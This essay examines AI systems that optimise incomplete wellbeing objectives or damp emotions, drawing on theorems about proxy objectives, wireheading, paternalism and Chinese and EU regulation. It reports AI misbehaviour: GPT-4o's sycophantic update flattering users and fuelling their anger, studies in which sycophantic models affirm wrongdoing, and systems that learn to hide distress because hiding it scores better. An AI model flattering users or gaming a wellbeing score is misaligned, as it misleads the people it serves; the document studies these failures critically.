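In their model, a person cares about *L* goods and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot an objective that rewards fewer than *L* of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can't raise one good without lowering another. The robot gives no weight to the goods that the objective omits, and it keeps raising the objective until it can go no higher.

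Their first theorem is that if a robot settles into a final state, every good omitted from its objective is at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the resources to increase a good that the objective rewards, so the state wouldn't be final.

That may not be a disaster if the lowest level is tolerable. The second theorem covers the case where it isn't. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when each good becomes less valuable relative to the resources it requires as a person gets more of it, given some technical conditions. Under this assumption, for any level of overall utility, however low, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually leave the person below that level if at least one omitted good can fall far enough.

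Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Overall utility is the sum of these four goods, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because community wellbeing is hard to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and community wellbeing start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. Utility, the sum of the four, starts at 16. As the recommender trades diversity and community wellbeing for revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20 when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. In the paper's own simulation, utility also rises at first and then drops below its starting point, whichever two goods the designers reward.

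The theorems don't imply that every incomplete objective does harm in practice. Real systems rarely optimise anything completely, and people can switch them off. The same paper also shows that someone who keeps revising the objective can do better. The parts of wellbeing may also support one another for a long time before they compete, as when relief from constant panic improves someone's friendships.

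The most important assumption for damping is that the omitted good gets in the way of the objective. A system that rewards a calm voice probably won't threaten Ruth's love of music, because removing it wouldn't make her voice much calmer, but her capacity for strong emotion is at risk because losing it would make almost any measure of steadiness easier to raise. So if a system would score higher when a person had less of an omitted good, its designer should monitor that good.

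### Permanent smiles and electrodes

In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. An AI whose goal is to make people happy could similarly raise their happiness directly, without improving anything else in their lives. This is called wireheading, from the idea of wiring an electrode to the brain's pleasure centres, though the word now also covers drugs and other methods.

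*Happiness*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each. Wireheading might seem the most direct way to improve all of them. According to the section, most people dislike the idea, and even properly trained systems that avoid it might do something similar.

The false grins would be easy to detect, because people could say or otherwise show that they were miserable. Wireheaded people would truthfully report feeling wonderful. A strict hedonist would have to count this as a success, as with Nozick's experience machine. For anyone else, the sign of failure would be that people's happiness no longer responded to events such as a good exam result or a death. In this respect, wireheading is the extreme case of damping, with every spike removed and happiness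 held at the top of the scale.

A system would need great power over people's bodies to paralyse their faces or stimulate their brains, but most of the failures described earlier require much less. A filter can make a voice sound calm without any understanding of the person, and a system trained by trial and error can learn to hide distress rather than help the person if hiding it scores better.

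A more capable system would also be better at getting Ruth her refund, so greater capability doesn't automatically make things worse. In the example with ten units of effort, the outcome depends on whether the effort needed for hiding falls faster than the effort needed for helping. There is some reason to expect that it will, because real help often needs somebody else's cooperation, such as a manager who admits a mistake, whereas changing a score may need access only to Ruth or to the software. But this will vary from one problem to another.

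Capability also matters when the measure is itself an AI model. *Happiness* describes a model that learned from human ratings to estimate how pleasant a written scenario is. It gives −6 to touching a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted charger, a challenge that Amazon's Alexa once suggested to a ten-year-old girl. Such a model can help block obviously harmful suggestions. Training a system to maximize the model's score is riskier, because the system will look for unusual scenarios, where the model is more likely to be wrong.

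### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was flattering users and also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

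OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This fits Goodhart's law, since thumbs-up ratings are usually informative but agreeable answers can also earn them. However, OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't publish a test of each, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

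The model inflamed anger and a damping system would reduce it, but both effects can result from the same kind of mistake. A furious user may give a thumbs-up to a model that tells him he is right to be furious, while a system trained to lower his stress score is rewarded for calming him down. Neither reward depends on whether his anger is fitting, so the choice of measure determines whether the system inflames or calms it.

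Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good, and none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later said that this was the wrong decision. When experienced testers are uneasy about a system with excellent scores, the scores may be missing something.

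### Flattery and quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship.

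The Decoder describes one exchange from the study. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was wrong. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered no, praised the person's intention to clean up, and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

A preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged the narrator in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either affirmed the narrator's behaviour or agreed with Reddit, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of conversation. The table shows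 how the groups given sycophantic responses differed from the others on seven-point scales.

| What people rated | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |
| Quality of the AI's responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company choosing between the two models by ratings or intended use would therefore have picked the one that left people less willing to reconcile.

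The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, and those figures are the better guide to real use. But they record only people's stated intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they later apologised. The experiments also had no comparison group without AI, so part of the difference between the two models may come from the non-sycophantic model making people more conciliatory than they would have been on their own.

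One possible explanation is that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less and was less likely to consider their point of view. Suppose Ruth shouts at a colleague who did nothing wrong, and feels guilty. An AI that tells her she was only standing up for herself may reduce her guilt, much as a damping system would. But the guilt was fitting, and it might have led her to apologise.

A company can check for flattery by having both people in a quarrel describe it to the system separately. If the system tells each that they were right, it is probably flattering them. Researchers could also ask the colleague a week later whether Ruth had apologised.

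### Evidence of benefit and null results

AI advice can also be good. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. People with experience of giving advice, including teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, compared the most popular human replies with replies from two language models, without knowing which were which. They ranked the models' advice higher, and the gap grew when they considered long-term benefit.

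This is evidence against the idea that AI advice only pleases people in the moment. But the raters judged how helpful the advice was likely to be, and nobody followed up with the people who had asked for it. GPT-4o also did better than the newer GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy. In a second study, expert-guided revisions made the advice less sycophantic, but raters didn't consistently prefer the revised versions. A company that chose between versions by preference alone might therefore have had no reason to keep the less flattering one.

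Longer trials have found that some feared effects are small or absent. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The AI had access to earlier conversations for some people, a summary of a long questionnaire about them for others, and no personal information for the rest. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Because everyone used an AI, the trial can't separate the effects of using one from those of answering the same questions for five days.

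In a two-day pilot with 119 people, researchers read the conversations and noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content, so they changed its instructions to prevent this.

Akbulut and colleagues also summarise work by Kirk and colleagues (2025), who varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and found some effects on attachment. They also varied whether the chatbot could draw on previous conversations. This personalisation had no effect on how appealing people found the chatbot or on their social and emotional health, but it made them see it more as a friend than a tool. If attachment to a chatbot grows while wellbeing stays the same, a company that measured only attachment would overestimate its success.

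Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that after a 20-minute conversation with an AI, people reported following its advice about their health, careers and relationships. The quality of that advice therefore matters. To learn whether people benefited from following it, a company would need to compare their wellbeing some weeks later with that of people who had received no advice. If the two groups were equally well off, a high rate of compliance would suggest that the AI had influenced people without helping them. In research by Landes and colleagues (2026), however, few people adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly.

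The effects of talking to an AI may also change with repeated use. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, review evidence that it can reduce unpleasant feelings in the short term. Some of the research they cite also suggests that AI companions can improve long-term wellbeing and reduce loneliness among people who already have a moderate number of social contacts. But they warn that heavy users may come to depend on an AI for reassurance and lose patience with people who get angry or have needs of their own. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), whom Akbulut and colleagues cite, found that repeated exposure to sycophantic advice left people less satisfied with their interactions with other people.

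Denton and colleagues also suggest that people might flatten their emotional expression to match an agreeable, uncontentious AI. This damping would occur even though no one had built a system to cause it. They argue that this could happen but don't measure it. A researcher could test it by comparing how people write to their friends before and after months of heavy AI use, with similar people who rarely use it as a control group.

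### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

A system can also learn the wrong thing from an attempt to improve wellbeing. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Its recommender gave these videos a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of users.

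The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The group with the boost had 14.75 percent higher late-night use and 2.18 percent higher total use. The increase persisted for weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. It then used these users' responses to the bedtime reminders as evidence that they liked celebrities, and showed them more celebrity videos, which kept them watching.

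Their explanation fits the pattern, but the reminders may also have failed simply because people enjoyed the clips. Late-night use was already higher during the campaign, so the recommender didn't cancel out an initial success. The size of the effect is also surprising, because only 18 percent of the group with the boost received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the others, and the platform stopped boosting a reminder after it had appeared once in a user's feed. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before designers rely on the exact figures.

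The same thing could happen with calming videos in a call centre. If Ruth watches a montage of her daughter to the end because she misses her, a recommender trained to increase viewing time will show her more montages, whether or not they help. The company would detect this by keeping a comparison group for several weeks after the intervention and recording which videos the system chose and how long people watched them.

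The outcomes Luo and colleagues list are hours of use and the kinds of video people watched. Some users may have slept less and regretted it, while others may have enjoyed a better selection of videos when they would have been awake anyway. To tell these groups apart, the platform would have had to ask people how they slept and how they felt the next day.

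## How to judge whether an emotion-reducing system respects the person

A video platform that wants its users to sleep more could lock them out at midnight. Many would sleep better and still object that their bedtime is their own business. Better evidence about their wellbeing wouldn't resolve their objection, which is to the platform making the decision at all.

### Care and respect

The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguishes caring about people from respecting them. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), he argues that a person's good is what we should want for them insofar as we care about them. Someone who cares about Ruth wants things to go well for her, and may discount her wishes when following them would harm her. Someone who respects her accepts that she has authority over her own life, so her wishes count even then. This kind of respect doesn't require thinking highly of her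 judgement.

Suppose Tomas's daughter secretly switches on the grief treatment through an app on his phone. He sleeps through the night, eats properly and starts seeing his friends again. His daughter has cared for him without respecting him. Now suppose the clinic offers Tomas the treatment openly. He understands that it would probably help, but refuses because he wants to grieve for his wife without it, and he has a terrible year. The clinic respects his choice by accepting his refusal, even though the choice lowers his wellbeing.

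To respect Tomas, the system has to treat his refusal as a limit on what it may do to raise his score. Adding autonomy to the list of goods that make up wellbeing, as Reichlin does, doesn't set that limit. If the secret treatment lowers Tomas's autonomy by 2 points and raises his health by 5, a system that adds up the goods will still switch it on. If the designer gives autonomy more weight, the system could then override one of his choices to protect several later ones.

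### Objections to paternalism

On the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's standard account of paternalism, one person acts paternalistically towards another by interfering with the other's liberty or autonomy, without consent, in the belief that this will make the other better off. Ruth's employer does this if it secretly softens her emails for her own good, but not if she asked it to. It is also not paternalism if the employer softens her emails only to spare her manager, although she may then have more reason to complain.

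John Stuart Mill gave the best-known arguments against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. One of his arguments was that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than officials do, and that officials rely on generalisations that may be wrong or may not fit the case.

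This argument gets weaker as systems learn more about individuals. Software that has processed three years of Ruth's emails might predict better than she can which ones she will regret. It still might not identify why she sent them, but a designer who relied only on Mill's point about knowledge would have to abandon the argument whenever the software was more accurate than Ruth.

Mill also argued that people develop judgement and self-control by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. If software settles every quarrel before Ruth has decided what to do about it, she gets no practice. This argument holds even when the software is right, but it is a weak objection to a single intervention because it mainly concerns habits.

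Mill's arguments don't settle the case in which the software is right and acts only once, but Darwall's idea of respect covers it. Ruth can still complain that the software treated her as someone with no say. A strict utilitarian will reply that a complaint matters only if somebody is worse off. That reply is consistent, but it implies that Tomas's daughter did nothing wrong as long as he never finds out.

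Dworkin accepts some paternalism. In *Paternalism* (1972), he suggests that rational people would agree in advance to some limits on themselves, as insurance against their own mistakes. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere, and thinks they should use a method that leaves people free if one exists, even if it costs more. By that standard, an employer can't justify a secret filter when it could offer Ruth a button that delays her emails.

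### When stepping in is defensible

Mill himself allows some interventions. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky and he knows it, others may warn him but not stop him. Mill makes an exception for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

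The clearest modern case is an acute crisis, such as when someone tells a chatbot that they are about to take an overdose. Interrupting them takes away a few hours of liberty but could preserve every later choice. Dworkin would accept an enforced waiting period because suicide is irreversible and people often decide on it when they aren't thinking clearly. His argument supports a delay much more strongly than it supports months of unwanted treatment.

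Some emotions also take away the ability to choose. A driver having a panic attack on a motorway may be unable to think about anything except escape, and someone in a manic episode may give away their savings without being able to weigh the consequences. Calming these people can restore their ability to choose, which respect for a person is meant to protect.

Any strong emotion can look like incapacity to someone who finds it inconvenient. Doctors usually judge capacity by whether a patient can understand the relevant information, see how it applies to them, reason about it and state a choice. Ruth would pass this test even though she is furious. She can say who docked her pay, how shouting at him might harm her, and what she plans to do. Her anger may make a bad choice more likely, but she is still able to choose.

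An instruction that a person gave while calm justifies intervening in a different way, because the authority comes from that person. Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. He ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to refuse if he begged to be untied.

Suppose Ruth tells her email software to hold anything she writes to her manager after 9 p.m. until 8 the next morning. At 10 p.m. she is furious and orders it to send an email. The software should still hold the email. Unlike Tomas, whose earlier ratings merely differ from his later ones, Ruth foresaw this conflict and said which instruction should take priority. She has also been this angry before, the delay is short, and she can still send the email in the morning.

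But if she has just learned that her manager will delete the leave records at midnight, her instruction no longer fits the situation. The software should let her send the email after she explains what has changed. Mill argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all of it. If Ruth could never cancel her instruction to dull her anger, the same objection would apply on a smaller scale.

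### Six questions to ask

Someone judging an emotion-reducing system can ask:

1. Does it remove the cause of the emotion, change how the person interprets it, dull the feeling or hide its expression?
2. Did the person ask for it, knowing what it does?
3. Can they stop it, and would they still be able to want to?
4. Is the emotion fitting, and does its cause remain?
5. Who gains from the calm?
6. Does it alter other people's emotions, or how those emotions come across, without their knowledge?

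Removing the cause is the easiest kind of damping to defend. If the system gives Ruth a false interpretation of her situation, that counts heavily against it, because she can't exercise authority over a situation that someone has misdescribed to her. Dulling and hiding leave the cause in place, so the system needs her agreement more when it uses them, though neither is wrong in itself.

The person's agreement has to cover the system's actual effect on their emotions. If Ruth ticks a box for "wellness features", she hasn't agreed to feel less joy at her daughter's exam result. She also hasn't agreed freely if she thinks her manager will hold a refusal against her.

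An off switch isn't enough if the treatment removes the person's wish to use it, as emotional blunting might. A designer can partly guard against this by making the treatment lapse unless the person renews it, and by asking about renewal only after they have spent time without it.

Damping a fitting emotion counts against a system when someone could still remove the emotion's cause, because the cause is then more likely to remain. Tomas's grief is fitting too, but nobody can bring his wife back, so easing it is less likely to hide a problem that someone should solve.

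It is usually fine for someone to benefit from another person's calm, as a dentist does with a calm patient. It is more worrying when whoever chose to reduce the emotion also caused it, as when an employer calms staff it has underpaid. That party has a reason to overestimate how much the calm helps the people affected, so someone else should check whether those people agreed freely.

Altering how other people come across also interferes with their ability to make themselves understood. If Ruth's sister phones in tears and a filter makes her sound cheerful, the sister has failed to tell Ruth that she is upset and doesn't know it.

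The answers to these questions can conflict. Ruth might ask for help sleeping tonight even though her anger is fitting and her pay is still missing. The system should help her, because the anger is hers to manage, and it can remind her once about the payroll office. Her request outweighs the fact that her anger is fitting because she can still pursue the missing pay in the morning.

If Ruth has given the system an advance instruction, her earlier request may conflict with her ability to stop the system now. The more a delay in stopping it would harm her, and the harder that harm would be to undo, the less weight the earlier request should get. Consent can also conflict with what other people are entitled to know. Ruth can agree to a filter on her own outgoing emails, and her manager has little reason to object, since people often tone down their emails before sending them. A counsellor who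 relied on those emails to judge her state of mind would have a stronger objection.

Whether the person knowingly agreed should be considered first, rather than added to the other answers in a points total. If they didn't, that should normally decide the matter against the system, even if the benefit is large. An acute crisis, a lost capacity to choose or an earlier instruction from the person might justify an exception. If the person did agree, the remaining answers help determine how far to trust that agreement and whether anyone else has a claim.

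### Callers and call-centre agents

The table applies the six questions to four cases. The verdicts on the workplace systems depend partly on how an employer runs them.

| | SoftVoice | First Horizon pilot | Brain-stimulation patient | Chatbot under China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of damping | Hides the caller's anger from the operator | Mainly dulls the agent's stress | Raises mood directly | Soothes the user |
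| Informed request | From the operator, not the caller | Agents chose the photographs and songs, but the stress score triggered the montage | Yes | Only by signing up to the service |
| Can they stop it? | The operator can | Depends on the employer | Through his doctor | By leaving the service |
| Fitting, with a remaining cause? | Sometimes | Often | His mood would no longer need a cause | The rules don't ask |
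| Who gains? | Operator and company | Bank, and perhaps agents | The patient | The user if in danger, and the provider |
| Are others altered unawares? | Yes, unless callers know | No | No | No |
| Verdict | Acceptable if callers know and complaints get through | Not acceptable without free refusal and action on workload | A short trial is defensible | Justified when life is at risk, too broad otherwise |

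SoftVoice, which makes angry callers sound calm, isn't paternalistic towards anyone, because the operator chooses to use it and it isn't meant to help the caller. So the caller's complaint has to be that the company has changed his message without telling him.

The company can reply that nobody has a right to sound frightening. An operator may turn down the volume or hold the headset away from her ear. This reply is good in the case of an abusive caller, who isn't entitled to inflict his hostility on her. It is weaker for a caller with a legitimate complaint, because an operator who turned down the volume would still recognise his tone.

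The operator and the caller can both get most of what they want. The company could mention the conversion in its recorded greeting, show the operator a small sign that the caller is angry, and let whoever handles complaints hear the original recording. Those changes would make SoftVoice respect the caller as well as the operator.

The First Horizon pilot, in which a stress score triggered a calming montage of a call-centre agent's own photographs, does worse. The agents knew about the montage and helped make it, which counts in its favour. But much of their stress was probably a fitting response to long queues and angry customers, and the montage changed neither. The bank benefited from getting agents ready for the next call, and it also decided how many calls they took.

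Agents should be able to look out of the window for a minute instead, without anyone recording it as a refusal. The bank should also reduce the workload after a run of high scores. Agents would then have little to object to in the montage, and some might be glad of it. A bank that did neither would be using their affection for their families to make a bad shift bearable.

### A patient who wanted to be happier

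*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Stronger stimulation made him feel happier, until the happiness became overwhelming. He later asked for a higher setting than his treatment required because he wanted to feel a bit happier, and his doctor declined.

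His request does well on most of the questions that count against a workplace system. He made it himself, had felt what stronger stimulation was like, and was the one who would gain. If respecting people means letting them decide about their own lives, refusing him seems odd.

Mill's principle would forbid others from preventing the patient from raising his own mood, but it doesn't oblige a doctor to raise it for him. Doctors regularly refuse requests for treatments they think have no medical purpose. This defence of refusing is weaker here than usual, because the patient already has the implant and can't change the setting himself, so the doctor's refusal decides how he will feel.

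A better reason for caution is that the stimulation might change the patient, and so change how he judges it. At the higher setting, he might no longer want it turned down, or he might feel nearly as good after a death as after a birthday. The risk resembles wireheading, except that the patient has asked for the stimulation and someone else controls the current.

The doctor could offer two weeks at a slightly higher setting, then return him to the old one before asking whether he wants the higher setting again. Someone who knows him should also note whether he still responds to good and bad news and takes reasonable care with money and safety. If he still wants the higher setting and his responsiveness and judgement are intact, the main reason left for refusing is the view that he would be too happy. Refusing for that reason would be the kind of paternalism Mill objected to, though a doctor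 might still refuse because of physical risks.

### A chatbot that must soothe extreme emotion

Since 15 July 2026, China has legally required providers of AI companions to calm some of their users. The requirement is part of interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued in April. According to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), the measures cover services that imitate a person's personality and offer continuous emotional interaction. They exempt customer service and work assistants that offer no such interaction, which would include most call-centre software.

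The agencies changed the duty between the draft and the final text. The draft appears in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025).

| | Draft, Article 11 | Final text, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service | Promptly identify safety risks that users face |
| Extreme emotion | Take "necessary measures" to intervene when users show extreme emotions and addiction | Promptly generate content such as soothing and encouragement to seek help |
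| Danger to life, health or property | Give preset replies that soothe and encourage the user to seek help, and offer professional assistance | For major financial loss or a clear threat to life, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Explicit plans for suicide or self-harm | Have a human take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Same as the row above, with no required human takeover |

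*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026) describes the final version as softer overall, and the removal of the human takeover supports that. But the takeover was a questionable safeguard. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) report scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.

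However, the final text is more specific than the draft about extreme emotion, and arguably stricter. The draft required unspecified measures for extreme emotion, which could have meant a reminder to take a break. It required soothing replies only when there were signs of danger to life, health or property. Providers must now respond to extreme emotion with soothing or similar content, whether or not the user is in danger.

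The measures don't define extreme emotion. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) instead translates the term as extreme ups and downs of mood, which might include a burst of elation. Article 13 also doesn't distinguish between fitting and unfitting emotions. If Ruth told a companion app that she was shaking with rage about her pay, the provider would arguably have to soothe her, although it could also treat "encouragement to seek help" as a reason to direct her to a labour office.

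The breadth of the duty matters more because detection software makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve a real crisis, and the software catches 90 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of the rest. It will flag 90 real crises and 1,998 other conversations, so only about 4 percent of its interventions will reach someone in crisis. Reaching those 90 people may justify showing everyone flagged a kind sentence and a phone number, but it doesn't justify calling a relative of each one. The final text partly reflects this by reserving contact with relatives for clearer and more serious cases.

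Providers also have reason to soothe too readily, because missing a crisis risks a large fine, while calming a person who had good reason to be angry breaks no obvious rule. In City-Yuwa's translation, the fines are 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or for refusing to correct violations, and 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health.

Other articles of the measures protect the user's authority. Providers must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and must not make controlling users' psychology a goal of the service. An openly soothing reply seems compatible with that ban, but a model trained to keep users calm through hundreds of small, unannounced changes of tone would be much harder to reconcile with it. The right to leave also doesn't help someone who wants to keep talking without being soothed, because the measures give users no right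 to switch the soothing off.

Providers must have users supply information such as an emergency contact when they register. Naming a contact is only a little like giving an advance instruction, because users have to comply to get the service and may not expect the provider to call. A woman might name her husband and later write in despair about how he treats her. Providers should let users choose what the contact may learn, and let them change the contact privately.

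A company can also fail to respect users when it withdraws a service to comply with a protective rule. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut down users' custom personas around 15 July. Some users had spent years training personas to sound like dead relatives or partners, and they mourned losing them. The rules ban virtual relatives only for minors, and Geopolitechs notes that the final version dropped the draft's ban for elderly users. If Tomas had been talking to such a persona of his wife, he would have had about ten days' notice of the shutdown and no say in the decision.

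When a user's life is in danger, a chatbot's intervention is defensible on grounds that Mill and Dworkin allow. The duty is too broad when it covers extreme emotion alone, although one visible message does little harm. The provider could ask, "Do you want help calming down, or help with what happened?" This might satisfy the duty to encourage people to seek help, and it lets the user choose.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, contrasts the draft with state laws in the US. She writes that the American approach lets users decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI and intervenes in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach starts from users' vulnerability. After the measures took effect, she told Legal Affairs Reference that regulators will have to keep working on the balance between autonomy and protection (*Using Institutional Safeguards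 to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, 2026).

### What EU law restricts

The European Union restricts detecting emotions more than responding to them. Its AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). The law firm Freshfields says the ban mainly aims to prevent discrimination and intrusion where power is unequal. This is similar to the concern about who benefits when a person is calmed, since a worker can't easily refuse an employer.

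The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out. If a European bank copied the First Horizon pilot, the stress score's legality could therefore depend on its inputs. A score based on an agent's tone of voice would probably be illegal. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, general monitoring for stress or burnout does not count as a medical or safety use. A score based on transcripts and queue times would probably fall outside the ban, although the agent might find it just as intrusive.

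Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't cover tracking customers' anger, for example to help employees cope. So a European version of SoftVoice could probably avoid the ban even if it did infer the caller's emotions. Deployers of systems that recognise emotion from biometric data must inform the people exposed to them. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this transparency duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It would give some callers the notice that respect requires.

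Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban counts as high-risk, which brings further duties. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. A companion chatbot that infers sadness only from what users type falls outside these rules, because text isn't biometric data, but it must still tell users they are talking to an AI.

The Act's ban on manipulation applies to such a chatbot too. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

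That requirement leaves some disrespectful systems legal. If a chatbot persuaded a suicidal user that nobody could help, the harm would be obvious. If Ruth's employer used one to convince her that a software error had docked her pay, she would lose a day's wages and perhaps never complain. A court might well decide that this isn't significant harm, even though the employer deceived her to stop her asking for her money.

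## How to write and test a wellbeing objective

Leila has panic attacks on trains, and a company wants to build an app for people like her. If it trains the app only to lower users' heart rates, the app might also dampen their excitement or talk Leila out of travelling. To write a better objective, the company has to decide whose wellbeing counts and for how long, which account of wellbeing to use, what to measure, what the app must never do, what to reward in training, how to test the result and when to revise it. It should decide in that order because each answer limits the later ones.

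### State whose wellbeing counts, and for how long

The simplest choice is to count only the user's wellbeing. The company could also count the wellbeing of people the user affects, such as Leila's husband, who has to drive her everywhere while she avoids trains. But the app might then pressure her to take trains just to free up his afternoons. A rule against deceiving or harming other people protects him without giving the app a reason to use her for his benefit.

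The company also has to decide how to combine the results of different users. An average is easy to read but can hide serious harm. If 90 users gain 1 point each and 10 users lose 5 each, the average still rises by 0.4, so the company should also report how many users' scores fell.

The period can decide which design wins. Suppose one version of the app calms Leila at the first sign of fear. Her first month is 2 points better than it would have been, but she never learns that the fear passes by itself, and each later month is 1 point worse. Another version helps her stay on the train until the fear fades, which costs her 1 point in the first month and gains her 2 in each later month. After *T* months, the totals are

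calming at once: 2 − (T − 1) = 3 − T

staying on the train: −1 + 2(T − 1) = 2T − 3

The two versions are equal after two months. A one-month trial would favour calming her at once, but after six months she has lost 3 points with that version and gained 9 with the other.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the training of most language models judges answers over far too short a period, since an answer ordinarily succeeds if a rater or user likes it at the time. They want companies to train and evaluate at least one widely available, opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing, defined as how far a conversation supports someone's life over the following days, weeks or longer. Wellbeing in this sense can include discomfort, just as an athlete in pain from a hard training session may be proud of it.

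They group the design choices into "when", "who" and "how". "When" is the period over which outcomes are measured, and they would include delayed ones such as regret, clarity and progress towards the user's goals. "Who" is whose interests count. They would consider the user's interests, limit harm to other people and to a society's shared understanding of the facts, and check whether the model flatters some groups of users and challenges others. "How" is the role the assistant plays.

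### Choose an account of wellbeing, or spread confidence over several

A company could pick one account of wellbeing, which makes the objective easy to explain and check. But if that account is mistaken, the app will optimize for the wrong thing. Alternatively, the company could decide how confident it is in each account and choose the policy that scores best on average across them, weighted by that confidence.

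The table compares three policies for people with frequent panic attacks. Full damping shrinks every emotional spike. Under user control, the app damps only panic attacks, and only when the user wants it to. The 0-to-10 scores are invented, and the averages assume equal confidence in the three accounts.

| Policy | Pleasure | Informed preference | List of goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damping | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5.0 |
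| Full damping | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4.3 |
| User control | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.3 |

Full damping does best on the pleasure account of wellbeing because it removes a great deal of fear. It does badly on the other accounts because most people who understood it would not want to lose their joy and anger too, and because their relationships might suffer.

Suppose the company's confidence in hedonism is *h*, and it splits the rest evenly between the other two accounts. The expected scores are

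full damping: 8h + 2.5(1 − h)

user control: 7h + 7.5(1 − h)

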